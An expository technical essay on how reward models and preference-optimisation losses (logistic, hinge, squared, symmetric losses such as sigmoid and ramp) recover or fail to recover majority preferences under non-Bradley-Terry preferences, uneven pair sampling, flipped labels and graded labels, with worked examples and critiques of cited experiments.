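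- B: 0.40 + 0.99 = 1.39 in the data, 0.57 + 0.82 in the model.
- C: 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41 in the data, 0.23 + 0.18 in the model.

If one response scores higher than another, its predicted win total is also higher, because it has a better predicted chance of beating each remaining response and a better than even chance of beating the lower-scoring response. So when all pairs are equally common, the logistic fit ranks responses by their win totals.

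Ranking by win totals is a voting rule called the Borda count. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with noticing that Bradley-Terry rewards follow it. Unlike the sign of the majority, the Borda count depends on the size of each win, so B comes first in the example because its near-unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow defeat by A.

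Other losses do no better here, although every loss in this table recovers the sign on a single pair.

| Loss | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues give the minimiser of the squared loss in closed form. With no assumption about preferences, a response's reward is its average probability of beating another response from the dataset, up to an additive constant (and a factor of 2 if the loss is (1 − t)²). This is the Borda count again, and here it determines the values of the scores as well as their order.

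Win totals agree with majorities if, whenever most raters prefer A to B, A also does at least as well as B against every third response. This condition is fairly natural, but the example violates it, since A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 99%. The earlier case of 70%, 70% and 75% satisfies it. The Bradley-Terry model is false there, but the win totals of 1.45, 1.00 and 0.55 still give the right order. This gives some support to Tang and colleagues' conjecture, at least when all pairs are equally common.

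### Why the failure can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap that minimises the conditional logistic risk on each pair is the difference of the true rewards, r*(y₁) − r*(y₂). The scores r* therefore minimise the conditional risk on all pairs at once. Any other scores that minimise the average loss must also minimise the conditional risk on every pair in the data. Since the logistic minimiser on each pair is unique, these scores have the same gaps as r* on those pairs, so their gaps have the correct signs.

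Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for every pair that occurs in the data, however rarely. The reward gap is also right for two responses that raters never compare directly if a chain of compared pairs links them, because the gaps along the chain add up to it.

In the example, the model would require A's odds against C to be 1.5 × 99, or about 149 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

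Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that makes the Bradley-Terry model hold exactly. For each prompt, one process generates the winner and another independently generates the loser. A response's reward is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. A developer who takes all winners from a strong language model and all losers from a weak one is roughly in this situation. The guarantee then concerns distinguishing which model wrote a response, and this may or may not match what people would prefer.

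### Which pairs raters compare

When the Bradley-Terry model is false, the fit depends on how often each pair appears. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the logistic loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on each pair, weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. The fit therefore favours accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

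In the table below, raters' preferences between A, B and C never change.

| Comparisons of A–B, A–C and B–C | Scores of A, B and C | Predicted probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 1.22, 1.51, 0 | 43% |
| In the ratio 4 : 1 : 1 | 1.45, 1.26, 0 | 55% |
| No A–B comparisons | 0.41, 4.60, 0 | 1.5% |
| No A–C comparisons | 5.00, 4.60, 0 | 60% |

A scores higher than B once A–B comparisons are about 1.95 times as common as each of the others. The third row is the most worrying for a developer because the model predicts the wrong preference on the missing pair with near certainty, while its loss reveals no problem because it fits both observed pairs perfectly.

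When pairs are sampled unevenly, the condition on win totals may also fail to guarantee the correct order. Suppose four responses are ordered from best to worst, and the better one wins 60% of the time in any pair. If nearly all comparisons are first against fourth, second against third and third against fourth, the first response's fitted reward is about 0.41 above the fourth's. The second response's is about 0.81 above the fourth's, through its comparisons with the third, so the second outranks the first.

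The Borda result can hold even when some responses are sampled more often than others. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fit still ranks each response by its average win rate against that distribution. This rule no longer holds when the pairs are sampled in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The site uses the same Bradley-Terry fit for its leaderboard and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

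### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from any Bradley-Terry model. For three responses, they add up the log-odds around the triangle, A over B, then B over C, then C over A. They call this sum the curl. If the log-odds are differences of scores, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the curl is zero. For A, B and C it is

0.41 + 4.60 − 0.41 = 4.60.

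Triangle-curl, which they write as I, is the average of the squared curl when three responses are independent draws from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry representation exists. Three draws from A, B and C are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the curl is zero, so in the example I = (2/9) × 4.60² ≈ 4.7. (That this is so close to the curl itself is a coincidence.)

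With unrestricted scores, a reward model's lowest achievable excess logistic risk is at most I/24. In the proof, the scores whose gaps are closest to the log-odds have a mean squared error of I/3. The conditional risk has curvature of at most 1/4, so an error of e in a gap adds at most e²/8 to the risk, and a mean squared error of I/3 therefore adds at most I/24. A limited network adds a term to the bound for its error in approximating these scores. Making the network larger removes that term but does not change the triangle-curl.

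The lowest excess also has a lower bound, δ²I/6, which requires all true and predicted probabilities to lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, B's 99% win rate means δ must be below 0.01, so the bounds put the lowest excess between about 0.00008 and 0.195. The actual value is 0.065. The bounds are much tighter for milder preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the bounds are 0.018 and 0.040, and the actual value is 0.038.

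A reward function can have positive excess risk without getting any sign wrong. The next table gives the accuracy of the logistic fit for four sets of preferences, where all pairs are equally common and ties get half credit.

| A over B, B over C, A over C | Curl | Highest accuracy for any predictor | Highest accuracy for scores | Accuracy of the logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 78% | 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
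| 70%, 70%, 75% | 0.60 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 60%, 99%, 60% | 4.60 | 73% | 73% | 66% |
| 67%, 67%, 33% | 2.08 | 67% | 56% | 50% |

The bottom two rows fail for different reasons. In the last row the preferences are cyclic, so no scores can get all three signs right. Most of the lost accuracy comes from using scores at all, and changing the loss could recover at most 6 of the 17 lost points. By symmetry, the logistic fit gives all three responses the same score. In the row above, the preferences are transitive because A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Correct scores exist, but minimizing the surrogate loss doesn't produce them. Triangle-curl detects both problems but doesn't distinguish between them, and it is larger in the row that loses less accuracy.

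### Inconsistent surrogates in ranking theory

Ranking theorists met both problems well before reward models existed. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, studied systems such as search engines that score and sort the results of a query. They first note that finding the order that minimises the expected number of misranked pairs is NP-hard in general. Computers can usually minimise a convex function efficiently, so a convex surrogate that always found the best order would be very surprising. The hardness comes from cycles, since without them it is enough to put each result above those it beats.

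The main negative result holds even when preferences contain no cycles. It assumes a low-noise condition: if X beats Y and Y beats Z, the net preference for X over Z is at least the sum of the net preferences for X over Y and Y over Z. Even then, no surrogate that applies a convex function to each score gap is consistent, given a mild assumption that every loss bounded below satisfies. Adding a margin that grows with the strength of the preference doesn't make the surrogate consistent.

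One of their proofs uses proportions on which the plain logistic loss also fails. Of all comparisons, X beats Y in 25%, Y beats Z in 1%, X beats Z in 50% and Z beats X in 24%. The net preference for X over Z is 26%, which equals 25% plus 1%, so the low-noise condition holds. Minimising the logistic loss gives X a score of 0.79, Z a score of 0 and Y a score of −2.47. Y has won every comparison with Z, but the model gives it an 8% chance of winning the next one. Y scores lower than Z because Y loses every comparison with X, while Z often beats X.

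This lowers accuracy on the training distribution by one percentage point, because Y and Z are rarely compared there. The drop is much larger if the model later has to choose mostly between Y and Z. The wrong ordering depends on the uneven sampling. When all pairs are equally common, the low-noise condition guarantees that the order of win totals matches the majority preferences, so the logistic fit gets the order right.

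Duchi and colleagues propose a loss that is linear in the gaps, with a penalty on large scores. It ranks responses by net wins. When preferences have no cycles, the loss is consistent if and only if that ranking agrees with every majority. For X, Y and Z, the net wins are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which gives the right order. For A, B and C, they are 0.40, 0.78 and −1.18, so B again comes first.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, reach a more favourable conclusion for the logistic loss in a different setting. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with half credit for ties. Gao and Zhou prove that any convex, differentiable and non-increasing loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent with AUC. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. The hinge loss is not consistent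 with AUC, although it is calibrated on each individual pair.

The hinge loss fails because its best score gap for a pair is 1, whatever the size of the majority. Three examples in a clear order would need a gap of 1 between every pair, but the gap between first and third is the sum of the other two. In the first row of the table above, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 78%. These rates fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the hinge loss gives A and B the same score, 1 above C. Raising A's score above B's would lower the loss on that pair by less than it would raise the loss on A and C.

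Gao and Zhou say their results differ from those of Duchi and colleagues because the problems differ. A more specific explanation than theirs is that the preferences on which the logistic loss fails can't arise in the AUC problem, because comparisons between positive and negative examples always follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two examples have probabilities p and p′ of being positive. Given that exactly one of them is positive, the odds that it is the first are p/(1 − p) divided by p′/(1 − p′). The logarithm of these odds is a difference of two scores, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

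Another option is to give up convexity. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) studies losses for which f(t) + f(−t) is constant, such as the sigmoid loss, and proves that they are consistent with AUC if they never increase and have a negative slope at zero. For the sigmoid loss, a stronger result is easy to check. If preferences are transitive, scaling up correctly ordered scores brings the risk on all pairs towards its lowest possible value at once, while a wrong sign on any pair keeps that pair's risk at least |2η − 1|/2 above its lowest possible value. Driving the average loss to its lowest value therefore gives A > B > C in the example, however often raters compare each pair. But the loss is not convex and is nearly flat for large score gaps, so gradient descent may never reach that value.

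### Raters who disagree

The example's preferences can come from raters who are each consistent. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 39% rank them B, C, A, and 1% rank them C, B, A. Pooling their comparisons gives the example's probabilities: 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A is a divisive response, ranked first by most raters and last by the rest, while B is a safe one that no rater ranks last.

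Putting B first is wrong if the aim is to predict what most raters will pick from a pair. If the aim is to please raters on average, putting B first may be right, depending on how much the 40% dislike A, which we can't tell from a 60–40 split.

Pooling can also create cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these probabilities to study how a reward model's internal features affect the problem. Responses with identical features must get identical scores. Dong and colleagues split the excess logistic risk into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses.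 The agreement cost comes from preferences that no scores can match once the features do distinguish the responses. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles.

The split is exact, but some of the conclusions need qualification. Their lower bound on the agreement cost assumes that no fitted gap is larger than the log-odds of its pair, a condition they call mild. The logistic fit to A, B and C violates it, predicting 77% for A over C when the true probability is 60%. In their experiments, on data including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Their theory assumes that each set of features contains the previous one. Any reward function available with fewer features is then still available with more, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise as features are added. Under that assumption, any rise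 in the total must come from the fitting or the estimation.

Gölz and colleagues judge methods by the average utility they deliver. In their model, each rater assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1. Raters choose according to their own Bradley-Terry models, with rewards equal to their utilities times a constant k. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the worst-case population. Some distortion is unavoidable because the sigmoid flattens out, so comparisons understate strong preferences. With k = 5, one comparison per rater and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. The Borda count guarantees a distortion of at most 6.4, and therefore so does reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty for leaving the reference model.

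The guarantee is much worse when the policy must stay close to the reference model, and distortion can then grow exponentially in k. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, one of which appears in nearly all comparisons but is almost never produced by the reference model. The logistic fit depends mostly on pairs that include this response, and it ranks the other two in the wrong order. Because the policy must stay close to the reference model, it can choose only between those two, and it picks the one that nearly everybody values less.

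### Scoring pairs instead of responses

All these failures come from deriving gaps from separate scores. A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input and returns a gap, so the one-pair theorem applies to it directly. With enough data and flexibility, it correctly ranks A over B at 60%, and it can represent a cycle. Tang and colleagues generally recommend training such a model instead of one that scores responses separately.

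It is harder to use, though. Choosing among 16 responses takes only 16 scores from a reward model, but there are 120 pairs to compare, and if the preferences form a cycle there may be no overall winner. Reinforcement learning also needs a different objective. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response raters prefer. The goal is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. That policy always answers A under the example's preferences, and gives each response a third of the time under the three-way cycle. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method attains the best possible distortion, about 2.5 at k = 5, whatever the reference model and however the dataset's pairs are chosen.

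## Wrong labels: what proofs and tests show about the sign

So far, a label against the majority has meant that raters disagree. A label can also be wrong because a rater misread a response or clicked the wrong button. In the simplest model of such errors, each label flips with the same probability ε, independently of everything else.

The data record a win for y₁ if y₁ won and the label survived, or if y₂ won and the label flipped. The preference probability in the data is therefore

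(1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

Suppose the first response in a pair is preferred with probability η, and labels are flipped with probability ε. The first response is then labelled as preferred with probability (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η). Subtracting 1/2 gives (1 − 2ε)(η − 1/2), so if ε is below 1/2, flips move the probability towards 1/2 but never past it. Every classification-calibrated loss therefore still recovers the sign of the preference on a single pair. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the same for any population of examples when the predictor is unrestricted.

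Wrong labels do change the size of the gap. With ε = 0.2, η for the tides pair falls from 0.7 to 0.62, and the gap that minimises the logistic loss falls from 0.85 to 0.49. For a unanimous pair, the gap would otherwise grow without limit, but here it stops at ln 4, or about 1.39.

The labels alone can't show whether raters split 62 to 38 or split 70 to 30 with a fifth of the labels flipped, so any estimate of the error rate needs a further assumption. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy, and this estimate also depends on such an assumption.

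Flips also make the sign harder to learn from limited data. On the tides pair, scoring both answers equally now raises the expected logistic loss only 0.029 above its minimum, compared with 0.082 without flips. The number of labels needed to identify the majority grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so it is about 3 times as large at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as large at ε = 0.4 as it is without flips.

### When random flips defeat a convex loss

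Flips do more damage when the model can't choose each gap freely. Let u be the correct label times the gap. For the logistic loss f(−u) = f(u) + u, so the expected loss after flips is

(1 − ε)f(u) + εf(−u) = f(u) + εu.

The extra term penalizes every correctly ranked pair for the size of its gap. This matters if a model can rank a hard pair correctly only by making the gap on an easy pair very large.

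*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves that randomly flipped labels can make a linear classifier trained with a convex loss get signs wrong. The theorem covers convex, continuously differentiable losses that never increase, have a negative slope at zero and tend to zero as the gap grows, such as the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, the paper constructs four examples that some linear classifier gets right, but the linear classifier that minimises the noisy loss gets two of them wrong. The theorem applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of features, because the gap between two such rewards is the same weighted sum of the differences in features.

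The table shows their construction for the logistic loss with 10% of the labels flipped. Each response has two features, and the four comparisons are equally common. Before any labels are flipped, raters always prefer the first response.

| Comparison | Difference in features | Best gap for this comparison alone | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| 2 and 3 | (0.02, −0.02) | 2.20 | −0.14 |
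| 4 | (0.02, 0.10) | 2.20 | 0.98 |

Any positive weight on the first feature, with zero weight on the second, ranks all four comparisons correctly. Without flipped labels, that weight could grow to 1,000 and give gaps of 1,000, 20, 20 and 20. With flips, a gap of 1,000 adds about 100 to the expected loss, so the weight stays near 2.5 and contributes only 0.05 to each of the other three gaps. A large weight on the second feature then lowers the expected loss, because it widens the fourth gap five times as fast as it narrows the second and third. The fitted weights are 2.45 and 9.27, which give the second and third comparisons the wrong sign.

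Long and Servedio prove that stopping training early or limiting the total size of the weights doesn't prevent such failures. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) attribute the failures to the linear model instead of the convex loss. They show that richer classes, such as decision trees, learn the best predictor from the same data at any flip rate below 1/2. In the table, a model that could choose each gap freely would set every gap to 2.20.

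Reward models don't have quite that freedom, even with unrestricted scores. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with true rewards of 5 for A, 4.8 for B, 2.4 for C and 0 for D, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. Without flipped labels, the logistic loss recovers these rewards. When 10% of the labels are flipped, the gap between A and D shrinks from 5 to 2.14, while the gaps between B and C and between C and D each shrink from 2.4 to 1.61. This puts B 3.22 above D, so B outranks A.

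Flipped labels can change the order of the fitted rewards because they shrink large gaps in log-odds proportionally more than small ones. The log-odds then no longer add up, so the Bradley-Terry model no longer holds. If all pairs were equally common, the order would survive, because the logistic fit would follow the win totals, and flips pull these towards the middle without reordering them.

### Symmetric losses

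A loss is symmetric if f(t) + f(−t) equals the same constant K at every gap t. Replacing f(−u) with K − f(u) gives the expected loss after flips:

(1 − ε)f(u) + ε(K − f(u)) = (1 − 2ε)f(u) + εK.

Averaged over all comparisons, the noisy risk is (1 − 2ε) times the clean risk, plus a constant. Flips therefore don't change how models rank by risk, and the best model in any class, however limited, is the same with and without them.

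The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t), the "unhinged" loss 1 − t and the ramp loss are all symmetric. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at a gap of −1 to 0 at a gap of 1 and is flat elsewhere. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and added constants. The 2010 theorem does not apply to it because it falls below zero without limit.

A loss can be unaffected by flipped labels and still be inaccurate. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives linearly separable data with no flipped labels on which minimising the unhinged loss, with a limit on the size of the weights, gets half the examples wrong.

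In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply symmetric losses to reward modelling and also use them to replace DPO's logistic loss, in a method called SymPO. Their noise model has two flip rates, ε_p for labels that should be +1 and ε_n for labels that should be −1, both below 1/2. They argue that the two rates reduce to one, because swapping the responses reverses both the label and the gap.

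This argument works if the dataset contains each pair in both orders equally often. The common rate is then the average of ε_p and ε_n. The argument doesn't work for a fixed order. If y₁ always comes first, η = 0.6, ε_p = 0.4 and ε_n = 0, then y₁ wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the recorded comparisons, and minimizing any calibrated loss gives the wrong sign. The proof averages the flip rate over the whole dataset, but the result requires both labels to flip at the same rate on each pair.

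Their motivating example is an annotator who favours responses from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3 whatever their quality. Shuffling the order of the responses wouldn't cancel this bias, because it depends on which model wrote a response, not on its position. Once errors push a pair's η across 1/2, no loss function can recover the true preference from the labels alone, because they look exactly like labels from raters who prefer the other response. *CleanRM* (2026) makes a similar point about labels on single responses: where the flip rate is high, the gradient pushes the model toward the flipped label. Correcting this requires information from outside the noisy data, such as a small set of clean labels.

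Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real error rates vary between pairs and are higher when the responses are similar. If both labels on a pair flip at the same rate ε, a symmetric loss multiplies that pair's weight by 1 − 2ε. A model that can't fit every pair would then get the error-prone pairs wrong first.

### Whether the ranking is right

Nishimori and colleagues also claim that minimising any classification-calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward, which orders responses by their true rewards. They assume that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward and that every pair appears in the data. Their proof applies the one-pair theorem to every pair at once, but a predictor based on score differences may not be able to minimise the loss for every pair simultaneously. The earlier example, where A beats B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 99% of the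 time, meets both assumptions, yet minimising the logistic loss ranks B above A.

The claim does hold for the two recommended symmetric losses, ramp and sigmoid. The ramp loss on each pair is lowest when the score gap is at least 1 in the majority's direction, so scores in the right order and at least 1 apart minimise the loss on all pairs at once. The same is true of the sigmoid loss in the limit of large gaps, as in the earlier example. The claim fails for the unhinged loss, because minimising it with bounded scores gives A and B the same score.

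They then prove that reinforcement learning on a rank-preserving reward, with the usual penalty, produces a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement, which depends on the sizes of the gaps. A symmetric loss doesn't tie those sizes to η.

### Tests with flipped labels

The first experiment uses pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The true reward of an image is its digit, and the Bradley-Terry model generates the labels, so a 2 is preferred to a 1 only 73% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random and trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs. They then measured how often the network scored the larger digit higher on 1,000 test pairs. The accuracies are averages over five seeds. The second column is calculated from the Bradley-Terry probabilities,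 assuming all digits are equally common.

| Flip rate | Training labels favouring the larger digit | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.1% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 74.9% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 0.3 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
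| 0.4 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses do much better once labels flip, but the symmetry theorem doesn't explain why. With unlimited data, the logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly at every flip rate in the table, because all pairs of digits are about equally common. The theorem also predicts no loss of accuracy for the symmetric losses, but accuracy with the sigmoid loss drops by 22 points. Both the advantage and the drop are effects of finite data. The logistic and hinge accuracies stay within about 2.5 points of the share of correct training labels, which is roughly what a network would score if it memorised its labels and copied them to similar pairs.

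The unhinged loss does poorly on unflipped labels because it is linear in the scores and the network clips scores to between −20 and 20. The minimiser therefore gives 20 to every digit that wins more often than it loses and −20 to the rest. This separates 5–9 from 0–4 but leaves ties within each group. With half credit for ties, the accuracy is 7/9, or 77.8%, almost exactly the figure in the table.

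The second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback Binarized. The table gives win rates, which are how often GPT-4o-mini judged the model's responses more helpful than reference responses. ROPO is an earlier method that mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses, and the experiment used only its loss.

| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
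|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Here even DPO loses only about 5 points when 40% of labels flip. The sigmoid loss beats it by 2.5 and 5.2 points at that rate, but it was already 1.3 and 3.0 points ahead without added flips, so robustness to the flips accounts for only about 1 or 2 points of its lead. The standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 2 points, come from ten rounds of generating responses, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

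### The price of a bounded loss

The ramp and sigmoid losses limit the influence of a wrong label by flattening out. If the model is confident that y₁ is better but the label is y₂, the slope is close to zero, so the label barely changes the model. But the same happens when the label is right and the model is wrong. On the tides pair at a gap of −4, the logistic risk has a slope of −0.68 and the sigmoid risk has a slope of −0.007. For the ramp loss the slope is exactly zero, so gradient descent can't correct the mistake from this pair.

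Mohri and Zhong accept that bounded losses may be robust to label noise but argue that they give weaker guarantees when a model's gaps can't exceed some size K. Their evidence is that the margin-capacity profile (the lowest normalised loss such a model can reach on a unanimous pair) tends to 1 for bounded losses as the required margin γ grows. But by their formulas it also tends to 1 for the logistic and polynomial hinge losses, so this limit doesn't distinguish bounded losses from these two.

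The sigmoid and logistic losses differ noticeably at moderate margins. With K = 1 and γ = 2, the profile is 0.83 for the sigmoid loss and 0.62 for the logistic. Without a margin, as in SymPO, it is 0.54 for the sigmoid and 0.45 for the logistic. But the profile also assumes correct labels, so it has little bearing on the noisy data for which someone would choose a bounded loss.

### Labels that record the strength of preference

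Flips make labels more random, and graded labels can make them less so. Some datasets record whether a response is "better" or only "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn such answers into a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same". They then minimise

Z f(t) + (1 − Z) f(−t),

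where f is the logistic loss. This is the cross-entropy between Z and the predicted probability. Because the expression is linear in Z, its expected value depends only on the mean of Z. If that mean is η, the expected loss is the ordinary conditional risk, with the same minimiser as before.

The gain comes from lower variance. The slope of the loss at gap t is σ(t) − Z, so noise in the label passes directly into the gradient. On the tides pair, a binary label has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.21. If 80% of raters answer "slightly better" and 20% "the same", the mean is still 0.7 but the variance is 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones, though it may be equal. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the difference between training loss and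 loss on new data.

The labels in the experiment were sampled from the preference probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Two small models were trained on these labels and tested on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons. Moving from binary to five-level labels raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for a Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a Gemma model. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the gain was under half a point. The simulated labels had the right mean by construction, so the experiment measures the benefit of lower variance but does not test whether human answers have that mean.

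Graded labels can change the sign of the learned preference. Suppose 60% of raters call y₁ slightly better, which is labelled 0.75, and 40% call y₂ better, which is labelled 0. The mean of the label Z is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45. This is below 0.5, so the reward gap that minimises the loss is negative even though most raters prefer y₁. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Raters would then be estimating other people's opinions instead of reporting how strongly they hold their own.

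Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object to choosing such numbers by hand, as well as to giving stronger preferences a larger margin, as Llama 2's developers did, or a larger weight, as in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Weighting can also reverse the sign. If strong preferences count three times as much as slight ones, the 40% in the example outweigh the 60%. The paper's method instead learns thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into levels. For instance, a gap between two of these thresholds most often produces the answer "slightly better". On held-out data, the method's predictions are within one level of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. It removes the need to guess the numbers, but its likelihood version still assumes that all raters share the same thresholds and that their answers follow a logistic distribution around the gap.

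## Experiments that change the loss and hold the rest fixed

The logistic, squared, exponential, hinge and Savage losses are all calibrated, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, training with any of them should give the higher score to the response most people prefer. The choice of loss should still affect the gap between the two scores and how the scores change during training.

A clean test would train the same reward model with each loss, tune each loss with equal care, and count how often the model predicts the correct sign on new pairs whose majority preference is known. The handwritten-digit experiment of Nishimori and colleagues comes closest to this. When no labels were flipped, all the losses it compared except the unhinged loss reached similar accuracy.

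Experiments on language models usually train a policy directly on comparisons and measure how often a judge prefers its responses to another model's. This win rate depends on the signs of the gaps, but also on their sizes, on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and on what it writes in cases the training data don't cover.

### Six losses and the regularisation strength β

Tang and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons, testing the logistic, hinge, squared, truncated squared, exponential and Savage losses on a summarisation task. They first relabelled a public dataset of compared summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they call "golden", so that the same model could both supply the training labels and evaluate the policies. They then trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps with each loss, using a range of values of β and two learning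 rates. Every 2,000 steps, they measured how often the golden model preferred a policy's summaries to those of a fixed opponent, which they had trained against the golden model.

For every loss, the win rate first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the starting model. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The six losses have similar curves when win rate is plotted against KL divergence from the starting model, with peaks at similar heights and distances. The exponential loss did slightly better than the rest, though Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is significant. Each measurement used 256 prompts, so the standard error could be as large as 3 points, and the experiment could easily miss a small advantage.

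What differs is the value of β at the peak. The squared and truncated squared losses do best at about 1, and the others mostly at about 10. The explanation starts from a Taylor expansion of the loss on one comparison, f(βρ_w), where ρ_w is again the log-ratio difference with the preferred response first. Near ρ_w = 0,

f(βρ_w) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ_w + ½f″(0)β²ρ_w².

The middle term has a negative coefficient, so it favours moving towards the preferred response. The last term penalises movement in either direction, and it is zero when the policy equals the reference model. Completing the square turns the whole expression, up to a constant and a positive factor, into

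(|f″(0)/f′(0)| βρ_w − 1)².

This is the IPO loss with β multiplied by the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|. A loss with a small ratio regularises weakly, so it needs a larger β.

| Loss | Ratio | β that matches the squared loss at β = 1 | Minimising ρ on a unanimous pair at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated squared | 1 | 1 | any value from 1 up |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | none finite |
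| Logistic | 1/2 | 2 | none finite |
| Savage | 1/2 | 2 | none finite |
| Hinge | 0 | none | any value from 1 up |

The ratio predicts the correct direction for the logistic and Savage losses, but a factor of 2 instead of 10. It predicts no difference between the exponential and squared losses. The hinge loss is a straight line around zero, so the expansion gives it no regularisation.

The tails of the losses must explain the rest, and Tang and colleagues also cite them. On a unanimous pair, the squared loss reaches its minimum at ρ = 1/β, while the logistic and exponential losses keep decreasing as ρ grows. Their slopes shrink faster when β is large. At β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the slope of the logistic loss is still 76% of its starting value, and that of the exponential loss is 61%. At β = 10, these figures are 1.3% and 0.7%. The measured KL divergences fit this account. At large β, the policy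 stays closest to its starting point under the two squared losses and moves furthest under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, with the hinge loss in between.

The factor of 10 is rough because the values of β that the paper discusses are powers of ten. With values this far apart, a true factor of 2 could appear as a factor of 10 or as no difference. The separate breakdown for the logistic loss also shows its best overall performance near β = 1.

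The quadratic term regularises differently from the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. It penalises ρ² on responses in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence matches that of the same penalty on responses the policy generates. If the policy starts generating responses unlike those in the dataset, the offline penalty may not reflect the change. Tang and colleagues construct a toy example with Gaussian mixtures, in which reducing the offline penalty can lead to a local minimum far from the reference. In their language-model runs, the offline penalty and the KL divergence rose together when β was large, but were less closely related when β was small and the policy moved far from the reference.

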